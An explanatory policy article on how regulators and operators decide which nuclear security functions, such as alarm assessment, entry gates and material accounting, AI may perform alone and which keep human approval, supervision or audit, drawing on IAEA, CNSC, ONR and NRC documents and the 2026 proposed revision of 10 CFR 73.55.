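# Deciding which nuclear security functions may be automated and which must keep human oversight

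## Nuclear security functions and where automation enters them

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear material or facilities. Reactors, fuel factories and stores of uranium and plutonium all need it. Sensors already raise alarms, badge readers open doors, and software keeps records of nuclear material. Operators and regulators of civil sites now have to decide which tasks an artificial intelligence (AI) system may carry out alone, which it may only assist with, and which a person must do or approve.

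### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear security shares much of its vocabulary and some of its equipment with nuclear safety, which protects people and the environment from the harmful effects of radiation. A training presentation from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the aims of the two fields side by side, and they are nearly the same. The fields differ in the causes of harm they address. A safety engineer worries about a pump wearing out, while a security manager worries about a person who has worked out which pump to break. This difference matters for AI because an error rate measured in ordinary operation is a poor guide to the error rate when someone is trying to cause errors.

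The two fields can also conflict. An emergency exit should open easily for staff fleeing a fire but not for a thief. The IAEA's 2013 *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, the top-level document in its security guidance, calls on states to design both sets of measures together so that neither compromises the other.

Safeguards are separate from nuclear security. They are the inspections by which the IAEA checks that states keep civil nuclear material in peaceful use, so the possible wrongdoer is the state itself. In 2025 this work involved nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's role in security is much smaller. Nilsson, who ran its Office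 of Nuclear Security for nine years, calls the difference fundamental in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025): the agency verifies safeguards, but in security it provides services to states that ask for them.

### Who is responsible

The IAEA says that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with the State", and later in the same document gives "prime responsibility" to the operator, meaning the licence holder. The two statements roughly describe a division of labour. The state passes the laws, assesses the threat and sets the design basis threat, which is the attacker capabilities a facility must be protected against. Its regulator issues licences and enforces the rules, and needs functional and financial independence from the companies it regulates. The operator has to keep the protection working at all times.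 Under this division, an operator that installs an AI system is responsible for what the system does, regardless of who wrote the software.

International agreements and guidance leave the details open. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which a 2005 amendment extended to domestic facilities. Nilsson counts 165 parties to the convention and 137 to the amendment, and finds no specific requirements for IT security in either. IAEA guidance is voluntary. Its core recommendations on physical protection date from 2011 and are now under revision, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) argues that AI, drones and cyberattacks have changed the threat in ways their drafters barely anticipated. The Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, would add a line telling operators to consider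 emerging technologies for their own security systems. That line would encourage adoption but wouldn't help operators decide which functions to automate.

### One facility, nine functions

A hypothetical small plant makes reactor fuel and keeps enriched uranium in a vault inside a fenced area. At two in the morning, a sensor on the fence trips.

A sensor alarm begins detection, but the IAEA's handbook on physical protection (a plant's barriers, sensors, guards and procedures against an attacker) treats detection as complete only after the cause has been assessed. The alarm and the camera images go to the alarm station, a room where operators assess alarms and pass them to responders. In alarm assessment, an operator decides what set off the sensor and whether it calls for a response. If the cause is harmless, such as a fox or a gust of wind, the alarm is called a nuisance alarm. In the handbook's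 description, automated subsystems carry information and images to the alarm station, and people use them to decide how to respond.

Meanwhile the barriers buy time. Only delay after the first detection helps the responders; an hour spent cutting through a fence that nobody is watching is worth nothing to them. Suppose the walls and doors still ahead of the intruder would take eight minutes to get through, and the guards need five minutes to arrive and interrupt. The alarm station then has three minutes to make up its mind. In general, assessment time plus response time has to be less than the delay that remains:

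A + R < D

The numbers are invented, but the inequality explains much of the appeal of automating assessment. Each second a machine cuts from A is one the operator doesn't have to gain by paying for thicker walls or more guards. The inequality also explains the worry, because if a machine wrongly dismisses the alarm, all of D passes without the guards responding.

The day shift arrives at seven and goes through access control, which includes identity checks, searches for prohibited items, and doors that open only for people authorized to use them. The vault has a two-person rule, so nobody enters it alone.

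Material accounting and control means keeping records of how much nuclear material is where inside a facility, and controlling who can move it. Under IAEA guidance, the records should cover the material's isotopic composition, quantity, type, location, use and movement, and the system should be able to raise its own alarm if some appears to be missing. Staff check the records against direct measurements, which they make by weighing the material, sampling it or detecting its radiation. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is called the inventory difference. It may come from an imprecise instrument, a clerical error or a theft, and staff can't tell which from the figure alone.

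The agency also recommends separating the accounting and physical protection departments, and barring each from the other's systems without permission, because a thief might work in either one. An AI product that pooled both departments' data to look for suspicious patterns would conflict with that separation. A plant that wanted to use such a product would need to find a way to resolve the conflict, which might be possible.

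An insider is a person with authorised access who could commit or help a malicious act, such as a manager, contractor or temporary worker. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, insiders were involved in nearly every theft or sabotage case whose details are known. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the person, but found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of two-person and even three-person rules. The eighth function is therefore to vet staff before they get access and monitor them afterwards. A contribution to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Application of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security* proposes using AI to detect insider threats at radiological facilities in Ghana.

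The ninth function is protecting the computers that the other eight increasingly depend on. Someone who can alter the alarm display, the badge database or the material records may not need to get past the physical barriers.

### Automation, autonomy and decision support

Automation carries out a set task by rules fixed in advance. Examples are a fence sensor that trips when a signal passes a threshold and a door that opens for a valid badge. Autonomy is a system's capacity to respond to situations that were not programmed in advance, as when a camera system detects an unfamiliar shape and dismisses it as harmless. In decision support, the system only informs or recommends, and a person makes the choice.

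AI makes these distinctions less clear. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2026), describes it as technology that lets computers do tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or processing language. Much of it now relies on machine learning. Dudenhoeffer (2025) explains in *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* that training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights until the inputs produce the desired outputs. Nobody writes the rule that the trained network follows. A trained image classifier may therefore do one narrow job all day without being automation in the same sense as the fence sensor.

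Dudenhoeffer also distinguishes predictive models, which industry has long used to find patterns in historical and live data, from generative models, which produce new text or images. Generative models are a less settled choice for security tasks because, as Nilsson warns, their output can be completely made up.

For deciding what to permit, though, the kind of model probably matters less than what the operator connects it to. A classifier that labels the object at the fence is decision support if the label appears on a screen beside the picture, but the same software acts autonomously if it closes the alarm without telling anyone. *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Nuclear Systems using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives machine learning an "assistant role" with "no decision or control privileges". An inspector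 can check a restriction like that by looking at the system's permissions, without understanding the model.

The restriction can still fail in practice, even if it formally remains in place, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator who accepts every label is not really making the decisions. The IAEA put overreliance on automated decisions in high-stakes situations on the agenda of its technical meeting.

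It is hard to determine how much of this automation is already in use at nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes adoption as being at an early stage, with pilot projects and limited deployment. The agency's call for research proposals, *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025), describes AI as increasingly deployed across the industry, including for security. These descriptions are consistent if use is growing from a low base.

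### Three forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" is at least as loose as "automated". It can mean that a person approves each action, supervises the system and can stop it, or audits its actions afterwards. If the system controls a vault door, approval means the door stays shut until an officer agrees to open it. Under supervision, the system opens the door itself while an officer watches and can lock it again. Under audit, the system opens the door and someone reads the log the next morning.

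Approval, supervision and audit offer very different protections. Approval adds time to every action, which the three minutes in the alarm station may not allow. Supervision works only if a person is paying attention and the action is slow enough to stop. Audit takes little effort and is good at showing patterns over weeks, but it can't reverse the removal of uranium from a vault.

Official texts often don't specify the form of oversight. An IAEA workshop on AI in safeguards produced recommendations to "maintain human oversight and controls of AI systems" and to check the quality of the output throughout a system's life. An organisation could adopt any of the three forms and say it had complied.

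### The IAEA's 2023 statement

The best-known attempt to say where people must stay involved is similarly imprecise. Mitchell Hewes wrote in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security*, a June 2023 article in the IAEA's magazine, that using AI to replace a human in nuclear security was not feasible, even with recent advances. Hewes wrote that physical protection, material accounting and control, and direct measurement all "require a human input". Hewes added that IAEA computer security guidance could help facilities identify which processes AI may automate and which should keep human oversight, "at least until the risks of this rapidly developing technology are known".

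Hewes gives two reasons. One is that models depend on their training data, so bad inputs, including manipulated ones, can lead to false readings. This problem is worse in security. Background information from the nuclear sector and the police is often confidential, as Nilsson points out, and predictive models become unreliable when the data are too few or unauthenticated.

The other reason is that it is often impossible to trace how a model reached a conclusion. Scott Purvis, who headed information management in the agency's Division of Nuclear Security, told Hewes that this makes the output hard to trust, and harder still where a model replaces a sensor. An alarm station operator who dismisses an alarm can be asked the next day to explain why, but there may be no useful explanation when a model dismisses one.

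The statement deserves less weight than an IAEA rule, though it is often read as one. It appeared in a magazine article, not in the agency's formal security guidance, which experts draft and states review. Its wording is also weak, because "input" is less than approval and a technician who sets a sensor's threshold could provide it. It can't mean that people must perform every step, since the agency's own handbook describes many automated subsystems. The three activities it names cover seven of the nine functions at the imagined plant, all except vetting staff and protecting computers, so it does little to distinguish between tasks. Hewes is openly enthusiastic about using AI to protect computers, and calls reduced reliance on human analysis perhaps its most significant advantage there.

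The article also predates today's models by more than three years. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can write out their reasoning before they answer, though it does not always accurately reflect how they reached the answer.

"Not feasible" can therefore no longer be assumed for every function and has to be argued again for each one. The two reasons behind that verdict still largely apply. Even a more capable model lacks images of real intruders at a particular site's fence in fog unless someone has collected them. A model's written explanation may not give the actual reasons for its output, so it does little to settle the doubt Purvis raised.

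Hewes expected the line to move, but did not say how to tell when the risks are known or who would decide. The guidance cited in the article is not much help either because, according to Nilsson in 2025, it did not specifically address AI. Regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada have since taken a different approach. Their joint paper, as described in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, ties the management of an AI system to the consequences of its failure and to how much it does on its own.

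## Sorting functions by consequence, autonomy and time to check

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, sorts AI systems into four regions on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how much a failure of the AI would matter for safety or security. The horizontal axis is autonomy, from systems that help a person decide to systems that make decisions themselves, either under a person's supervision or with little human involvement.

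| | AI informs or recommends | AI decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |
| Failure has little or no effect on either | Region one | Region two |

Operators have the most freedom in region one. In region two they have less time to step in when the AI goes wrong, but the consequences are minor.

In region three a lot depends on the AI, but someone can verify its output before acting on it. The regulators want a robust verification process there, because an unnoticed error could do serious harm. Their examples are tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems. In region four a person might be able to verify the output in principle, but not "within a reasonable time limit". The AI has to work properly, or a sturdier system has to limit the damage when it doesn't. AI-optimised control and protection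 algorithms might belong here.

The time limit makes this more useful than a general call for human involvement, since an inspector can measure how long a check takes and compare it with how long the operator has. The chart is not binding, because the regulators state in a disclaimer that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance. In September 2026 the NRC was still presenting the paper as a set of guiding principles for using AI at nuclear facilities.

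### Levels of autonomy

The labels on the horizontal axis come from the five levels in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261). Level 0 has no AI. At Level 1, "insight", AI helps with optimisation, operational guidance or business processes in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At Level 2, "collaboration", an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, "operation", the algorithm decides and acts under human oversight. At Level 4, the system is fully autonomous and does not rely on people.

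Level 2 is roughly what approval means and Level 3 is roughly supervision. Auditing a system's actions afterwards has no level of its own.

The scale also mixes autonomy with consequence. A program that reorders office supplies without human oversight would be Level 1 because it can't affect the plant, even though it is fully autonomous. A display that only shows sensor data to a guard commander is harder to place. It isn't quite Level 2 because it recommends nothing, but it can't be Level 1 because wrong data could affect security. The 2024 chart removes this problem by giving consequence its own axis.

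Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, has a clearer scale, with levels for information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Systems at the first two levels take no action. Software that highlights a person on a security camera feed gives advice. A gate that uses face recognition has limited control, because it can only open or stay shut, however complicated the recognition is. Because the gate has so few outputs, engineers can list the ways it might fail, even if they can't predict when it will. Adelard recommends working out how to assure systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

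### Dividing work between people and machines

Human-factors specialists divided tasks between people and machines long before AI was an option. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published a list of what each does better, in a report on air traffic control. They concluded that people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, repeating a task, calculating and doing many things at once. By that list, an alarm station's sensors would handle detection and its operator would handle assessment, which is how most people would still divide the work.

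The list is out of date, since machines now recognise many patterns that Fitts left to people. It also leaves out how automating one task affects the rest. Giving a task to a machine creates the new task of monitoring it. The CNSC, ONR and NRC ask designers to account for this work whenever they allocate a function to a machine, especially to AI, whose limitations or faults nobody yet knows how to identify reliably.

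In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division, splitting a function into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adapts their model to software security. It concentrates on the last two stages, defines five levels of autonomy, and sets a maximum level for each class of action. Under its scheme, an operator who can't meet the demands of the oversight role doesn't count as oversight.

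Setting the limit by action makes sense for nuclear security too. Raising an alarm and dismissing one are different actions, even if the same software does both. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an operator's time, while a wrongly dismissed alarm may let an intruder through. A plant could reasonably let software raise alarms by itself but require a person to approve closing any alarm.

### Four functions at the fuel plant

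Suppose the security manager at the imagined fuel plant is considering four AI products. The table shows which region each one falls in and a change that would move it to another.

| Function | How the plant uses it | Region | A change that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | Condenses published regulations for a manager who also has the originals | One | The manager rewrites the guards' response plan from the summary alone (three) |
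| Alarm filter | Suggests a cause, and the operator agrees before the alarm closes | Three | The filter closes alarms itself (four) |
| Automatic entry gate | Recognises a face and opens the way to the vault area | Four | An officer must agree before the gate opens (three) |
| Accounting anomaly detector | Flags odd records, which staff then check against the material | Three | The detector corrects the records itself (four) |

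Removing the operator's approval step moves the alarm filter from region three to region four, even though the software is the same. When the operator has to agree before an alarm closes, there is a chance to catch a wrong label. Without that step, nobody sees the mistake until it has taken effect.

The filter can move into region four even if the plant's procedures still require an operator to click to approve its decisions. The plant's barriers leave three minutes for assessment. If each picture takes 30 seconds to check, one operator can check six simultaneous alarms in time. If a storm trips twenty sensors at once, the operator can't get to the other fourteen, and the filter is working in region four for those.

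At the gate, a "reasonable" time limit depends more on how many officers and lanes the plant will pay for. If 120 people arrive for the day shift and an officer takes ten seconds to compare each face with a photograph, a single lane needs 20 minutes. An operator could put the gate in region four by calling that queue unacceptable, so a regulator should probably ask how the operator chose its time limit.

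The anomaly detector seems the safest of the three high-consequence functions, because staff can weigh the material before acting on an alert. But if the detector misses a theft, staff have no alert to verify. The same problem arises with an alarm filter that hides the alarms it classifies as harmless. For detection functions, checking what the AI reports is therefore not enough, and someone also has to examine at least a sample of the cases it did not report.

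ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), an account of trial discussions between regulators and nuclear companies, describes a proposal of this kind. A human radiographer now inspects X-ray films of welds for defects. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, are considering an AI system that would inspect and sort the films first. The radiographer would then review every film with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of those the system had cleared. The estimated benefit is around £20 million for a typical new plant.

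For the cleared films, human oversight would change from approval to audit. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at a 95% confidence level. A system that only just met it would clear about 100 of every 1,000 films with an actionable defect. A radiographer who checked one cleared film in twenty would find about five of those 100. Those five would show roughly how well the system was performing, but the other 95 defective welds would go forward unless another layer of protection caught them. ONR found no fundamental incompatibility with the UK's existing rules, but left the outcome to depend on the detailed design.

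### The simplest adequate technology

Before placing an AI system on the chart, an operator should ask whether the job needs AI. The CNSC, ONR and NRC cite engineering standards under which the technology for a task should be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few types of failure remain unknown. The three regulators conclude that AI may be the wrong choice where it would complicate an otherwise simple system.

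Adelard gives another reason to follow the rule. If engineers can specify the correct output for every input, they can usually write ordinary software to produce it, as with checking that a badge number is on the authorised list. AI is attractive when they can't, as with deciding whether a blurred shape in a picture is a person or a deer. Those are also the tasks where it is hardest to say what counts as a failure, let alone to test for every one.

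Simple technology still has to be adequate. A fence sensor with a fixed threshold is easy to understand, but it may raise so many nuisance alarms that the operator can't assess them all. The regulators suggest using AI together with the simplest possible technology, so that an unknown AI failure causes no harm. Two ways to prevent harm are to limit the AI's outputs and to isolate it from other systems. The regulators also accept that AI's benefits can outweigh its failures, as when a robot handling material in a sealed glove box spares workers a radiation dose.

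One of the waste-sorting proposals in the ONR trial combines AI with a conventional gamma detector. The AI would pick out particular items by sight, a job that workers do now, and the detector would then check how radioactive those items are. Current detection performance is about 80%, whereas the manual process sends no items to the wrong place. The detector makes up for some of this considerable weakness, but as described it checks only the items the AI picks out, so it may not catch the ones the AI misses.

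### Whether anyone can calculate the chance of failure

The 2024 paper also states, "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". The nuclear industry pioneered the large-scale use of such probabilities. In probabilistic risk analysis, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear engineers assign probabilities to component failures from historical data, tests and expert judgement, and combine them across thousands of scenarios. A component with no failure probability leaves a gap in this calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raises an earlier difficulty, which is that the classical method assumes engineers can broadly identify the ways a component might fail before they assign any probabilities.

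Taken literally, the regulators' statement no longer holds. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calculates a failure probability for a machine-learning component that detects signs for an aircraft's emergency braking system. The component looks at several images and reports a sign only if it detects one in enough of them. The same approach would work for a camera at a fence. Suppose the camera takes five images and the system needs to see a person in at least three, so that it fails if it misses the person in three or more. If the chance of a miss in each image is p, then:

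P(failure) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 0.1, the system fails about 0.9% of the time, which is more than ten times better than a single image.

But this formula holds only if each miss is independent of the others. If fog hides a person in the first image, it will probably hide the same person in the next four. When all five images succeed or fail together, the chance of failure goes back up to 10%. The braking study gives consistent failure across the images as its worst case.

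Random misses are also only part of the problem, since intruders may choose the conditions in which the system does badly. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between how well a model copes with random variation and how well it resists deliberate attack. Measuring how often random variation causes a model to fail can help engineers estimate a whole system's probability of failure each time it has to act, which is a safety question. Security depends on resistance to attack, and an operator could know very little about that despite having a sound figure for random variation.

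To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an operator would need about 30,000 independent, representative trials without a failure, and few sites could stage that many intrusions. According to Adelard, changing a model's training data or training process would probably require complete revalidation, so the operator might have to repeat much of the testing after an update. The model's own confidence scores cannot replace this testing, because Adelard finds little evidence that they match the chance of being right and advises against relying on them in operation.

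The latest assessments broadly agree with the 2024 statement. Adelard concluded in March 2026 that nobody can yet show that AI components are as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be. A month later, ONR reported that research had found no suitable way to assure AI where failure has significant consequences, although it saw signs that careful system design might be enough in some applications. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets three conditions for any reliability claim: a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. A vendor's claim of "99% accurate" usually fails at least one. Operators can now get a reliability figure, but probably not one that would justify removing the person from a high-consequence function.

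Nuclear engineers also use deterministic analysis, which doesn't depend on failure probabilities. It checks whether a plant's safety systems meet fixed criteria under worst-case assumptions. Applying it to AI would mean assuming that the alarm filter wrongly dismisses a real alarm and asking what else would stop the intruder. If nothing would, the lack of a trustworthy failure probability matters a great deal.

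### What 15 experts wanted

*Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the views of 15 specialists from US national laboratories. An AI task force at the US Office of International Nuclear Security sent them a questionnaire and held two discussions in August 2025. The specialists saw AI as a way to inform human decision-makers and did not want it to conduct operations by itself. That keeps AI in regions one and three of the regulators' chart.

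Most of the experts chose physical security monitoring, including alarm assessment, as a priority for AI. A similar number chose computer security, and many also chose insider threats. The experts disagreed about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Several thought the models could process documents, but one wrote, "I see no clear use case for LLMs at this point."

This is weak evidence for where the line between automation and human oversight should be. The panel was small and not randomly selected. All its members worked at US laboratories, and nine of the 16 people named in the acknowledgments were from Oak Ridge. Some laboratories sent a single group answer, so there were fewer than 15 independent responses. The questionnaire asked about appropriate levels of autonomy, but the published account doesn't tally the answers. The survey also didn't treat guards and alarm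 station operators at working plants, whom the result would affect, as a separate group.

In 2025, the panel of specialists close to the work regarded informing people as the natural role for AI, but their opinions can't show that people make better decisions with AI's help or would catch its errors. One expert proposed testing AI against human capabilities in realistic scenarios to see where it helps, adds little or gets in the way. Such results would be more useful than a larger survey and would let us base Fitts's comparison on measurements.

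### Weak points in the model

The CNSC, ONR and NRC say they make no claims in their chart about how to quantify risk. They don't specify how bad a failure must be to count as significant, or how many seconds make a reasonable time limit. Two plants could put the same alarm filter in different regions of the chart, and both could defend the choice. Outside standards don't settle the matter yet. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist and one of the paper's principal authors, said in early 2025 that there was "not a huge amount of consensus standards", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*.

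A more serious weakness is that a low-consequence tool can affect a high-consequence system. In the regulators' own example, a plant uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. The turbine isn't a safety system, but less maintenance makes it more likely to shut down unexpectedly. Each of these shutdowns can trigger a reactor shutdown, which puts extra demand on the reactor's safety systems.

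Something similar could easily happen at the fuel plant if an AI scheduling tool cut back on cleaning the cameras along the fence. Dirty lenses would produce worse pictures, so the alarm filter would make more mistakes and the operator would take longer over each alarm. The scheduling tool appears to belong in region one, yet it would have used up part of the three minutes. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that both direct and indirect uses of AI can make safety, security and safeguards problems harder to identify. An operator therefore needs to trace a tool's output to the decisions it eventually affects before calling the tool low-consequence. The operator also needs to reconsider the tool's placement when the plant uses it for something else, as with the summary that ends up in the guards' response plan.

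Fixed placements also work poorly for functions whose difficulty changes from hour to hour. One answer is to hand control to a human before the system carries out any decision where an error could cause major harm, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) proposes for AI in critical infrastructure generally. This would work for the accounting records, and for the gate if the plant can tolerate the queue. It wouldn't help the alarm station operator who gets twenty alarms during a storm and has time to check only six.

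The AI's permissions can also change with conditions. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a research design for nuclear control rooms that estimates risk from the situation and the operator's workload and confusion. When the risk is low, the AI may help with minor steps such as navigating the display. When the risk is high or the operator is overloaded, it can only suggest actions, and the operator has to approve each one.

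That is cautious about the AI, but it gives an overloaded person more to check. The design's assessment of the situation can also take up to 150 seconds, which would use most of the fuel plant's three minutes. For alarm assessment, the plant would probably do better to work out in advance how many alarms the operator can check on the worst night it expects, and to add staff or barriers until that number is high enough. If the plant can't do that, it should treat the filter as a region-four system from the start.

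## What regulators require people to do

The regulators' chart and Adelard's scale are advice, which operators can legally ignore. Binding rules settle some of the same questions in one of two ways. A rule can require people to do a task, such as having two trained officers search each vehicle at the gate, or it can require a result, such as keeping weapons out, and let the operator choose how to achieve it.

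If the law requires a person to do a job, an operator who wants to use a machine instead must get the rule changor obtain an exception. If the law specifies only a result, the operator can install the machine and argue from evidence that it works, though there is still little such evidence for AI.

### Rules that assume a person

The Southwest Research Institute reviewed the NRC's regulatory guides for wording that might conflict with AI. The guides describe methods the NRC accepts for meeting its regulations, but plants don't have to follow them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

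The largest category is periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which the guides imply a person does by hand. Another is radiation safety, where the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks, as the regulations themselves require. A language model could track the rules and draft a technician's report, but it couldn't take over the tasks reserved for certified professionals unless the NRC changed the regulations.

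The institute concluded that most regulations require an action to be completed but don't specify a human role. People seem to do much of the work at nuclear plants because it couldn't be automated when the rules were written. A plant might therefore be able to automate one of these tasks without breaking any regulation.

A few regulations restrict AI without mentioning people. Engineers who model a reactor's emergency cooling, or how well its steel resists fracture, have to use physics-based models, so they can't use a purely statistical one, however accurate it is.

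The review covered nuclear regulation in general, but the US rule on protecting power reactors from sabotage, 10 CFR 73.55, mentions people much more often than the institute's conclusion suggests.

### The US rule in force

The general aim of 73.55 is a result. According to eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the online edition of the regulation, a plant must be able at all times to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers up to the design basis threat. The rule then fixes many of the means:

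- Two alarm stations on the site must each have at least one trained and qualified operator at all times, with no other duties that would interfere.
- Someone with authority to direct the security organisation must be on site at all times, also free of interfering duties.
- At least ten armed responders must be available at all times inside the protected area, the fenced zone around the plant's important buildings.
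- Two trained officers, one of them armed, must carry out each vehicle search in the outer part of the site.
- Armed patrols must periodically check the protected area and the vital areas, which house the equipment that matters most to safety.

These requirements are expensive to staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The responders, alarm station operators and leader fill 13 posts, which takes about 55 people, plus more to cover illness, leave and training.

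The figure of ten responders already appeared in an earlier version of the NRC's rule, which called for "nominally" ten guards and other armed personnel and allowed no fewer than five guards. After a series of security orders in 2003, plants increased their patrols, according to the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). The 2009 revision then made ten the minimum for every plant, whatever its layout. Each plant must also work out how many responders its own defence needs.

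The rule is less definite about what the alarm station operator must decide. It requires a person in the station, but it makes the licensee, meaning the company, responsible for assessing every alarm. Other clauses make up for much of this vagueness. Each detection must set off an alarm in both stations, the operators in both must know how every alarm was resolved, and the licensee must record the cause of each one.

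Suppose a reactor installed the alarm filter from the imagined fuel plant. The filter would clearly comply if it suggested a cause and the operator decided. It would arguably still comply if it closed alarms itself and listed them on both screens, because the operators would know the outcome. Human oversight would then have dropped from approval to supervision, or to audit if nobody read the list until morning. A filter that hid the harmless alarms would break the rule. The rule is harder to apply to software inside a camera that never raises an alarm in the first place, because there is nothing to announce or record.

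The rule's strictest approval requirement is that an operator can't change a detector's status, or deactivate a lock at an entrance to a protected or vital area, unless the operator in the other station knows and agrees. Read literally, the requirement applies to operators but not to software that takes these actions by itself, a possibility the drafters probably never considered.

### The 2026 proposal

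In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The commission published its proposal on 26 June 2026 and took comments until 27 July. The proposal would replace many prescriptive requirements with performance criteria (NRC, 2026). Plants that comply with the current rules would also comply with the new ones, so they would not have to change anything.

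The proposal was apparently still pending in late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactor programmes, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

| Matter | Rule in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm stations | Two on site, each with an operator at all times | The same |
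| Security leader | One on site at all times | The same, unless technology provides an alternative |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the plant's analysis calls for, with offsite responders allowed |
| Vehicle searches | Two officers in the outer site, one armed | By "technology or personnel" |
| Patrols | Armed patrols of protected and vital areas | Periodic checks of outdoor areas, with nobody named |
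| Lighting | At least 0.2 foot-candles in specified areas, or low-light technology | Lighting, low-light or equivalent technology |

The lighting change is smaller than it looks, because the present minimum is a dim two lux or so and plants can already use low-light cameras to help meet it. The NRC argues that modern systems detect intruders at longer range, and more accurately and reliably, than a person can in that light. It gives no test results with this claim, but a plant could run its own test by having staff walk the fence line at night.

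The proposal would change the surveillance rules more. The licensee must now continuously watch the land it controls, using patrols, video or both. The proposal would instead require surveillance "as needed" to meet the overall design requirements. It would also drop the requirement for a clear strip beside the perimeter barrier, which lets operators see what set off a sensor. The commission says that better detection equipment has greatly reduced or eliminated the need for such strips. Plants would still have to detect attempts to get through the barrier, and record video from before and after each alarm.

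### Alarm assessment under the proposal

The staffing of the alarm stations would barely change. The proposal keeps both stations, the qualified operator in each, the ban on duties that interfere with the operators' work, and the rule that no one may switch off a detector without the other operator's agreement. To leave a station empty, a plant would have to apply to the commission and show that its alternative protected the reactor equally well.

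The proposed paragraph, though, no longer requires licensees to assess and respond to all alarms or to record each alarm's cause. It still requires that at least one station be able to detect and assess alarms after any single attack, and that both operators know how each alarm was resolved.

Dropping the requirement to record each alarm's cause could matter more for an AI filter than any of the proposal's changes to lighting. The easiest way to audit a filter is to compare the causes it gave with the causes staff later found. A separate section on records, 73.70, also covers alarm logs, so plants would probably still keep some account of each alarm. Plants could also record causes voluntarily, and one that bought a filter would have strong reason to.

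### Technology in place of the onsite leader

Paragraph (r) of 10 CFR 73.55 lets a plant operator propose an alternative to any requirement. The operator must send the NRC an analysis showing that the alternative protects the reactor at least as well as the measure it would replace, then wait for approval.

The proposed 73.55(r)(4) would let a plant substitute technology for either of two requirements without prior approval: the onsite leader, and the bullet-resisting construction of the control room, the central alarm station and the last entry checkpoint. The plant would have to describe the alternative in its security plan and keep a technical basis on file.

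The shortcut also has a lower standard of proof. The technical basis only has to show that the plant still meets the overall performance requirements in paragraph (b), not that the technology does the leader's job as well as the leader did. A plant with strong barriers and many guards might meet those requirements even if the technology is a fairly poor substitute.

The proposal doesn't specify the technology, but the most likely candidate is a communications link to an offsite leader, who might cover several small reactors at once. A person would still be in command, and the main new risk would be losing the link during an attack. However, the wording doesn't exclude software that directs the guards itself. Such software would belong in region four of the regulators' chart, since nobody could check its orders in the minutes available. The shortcut would remove review before use for the sort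 of system that most needs it. Limiting the alternative to a qualified person working offsite would solve most of the problem.

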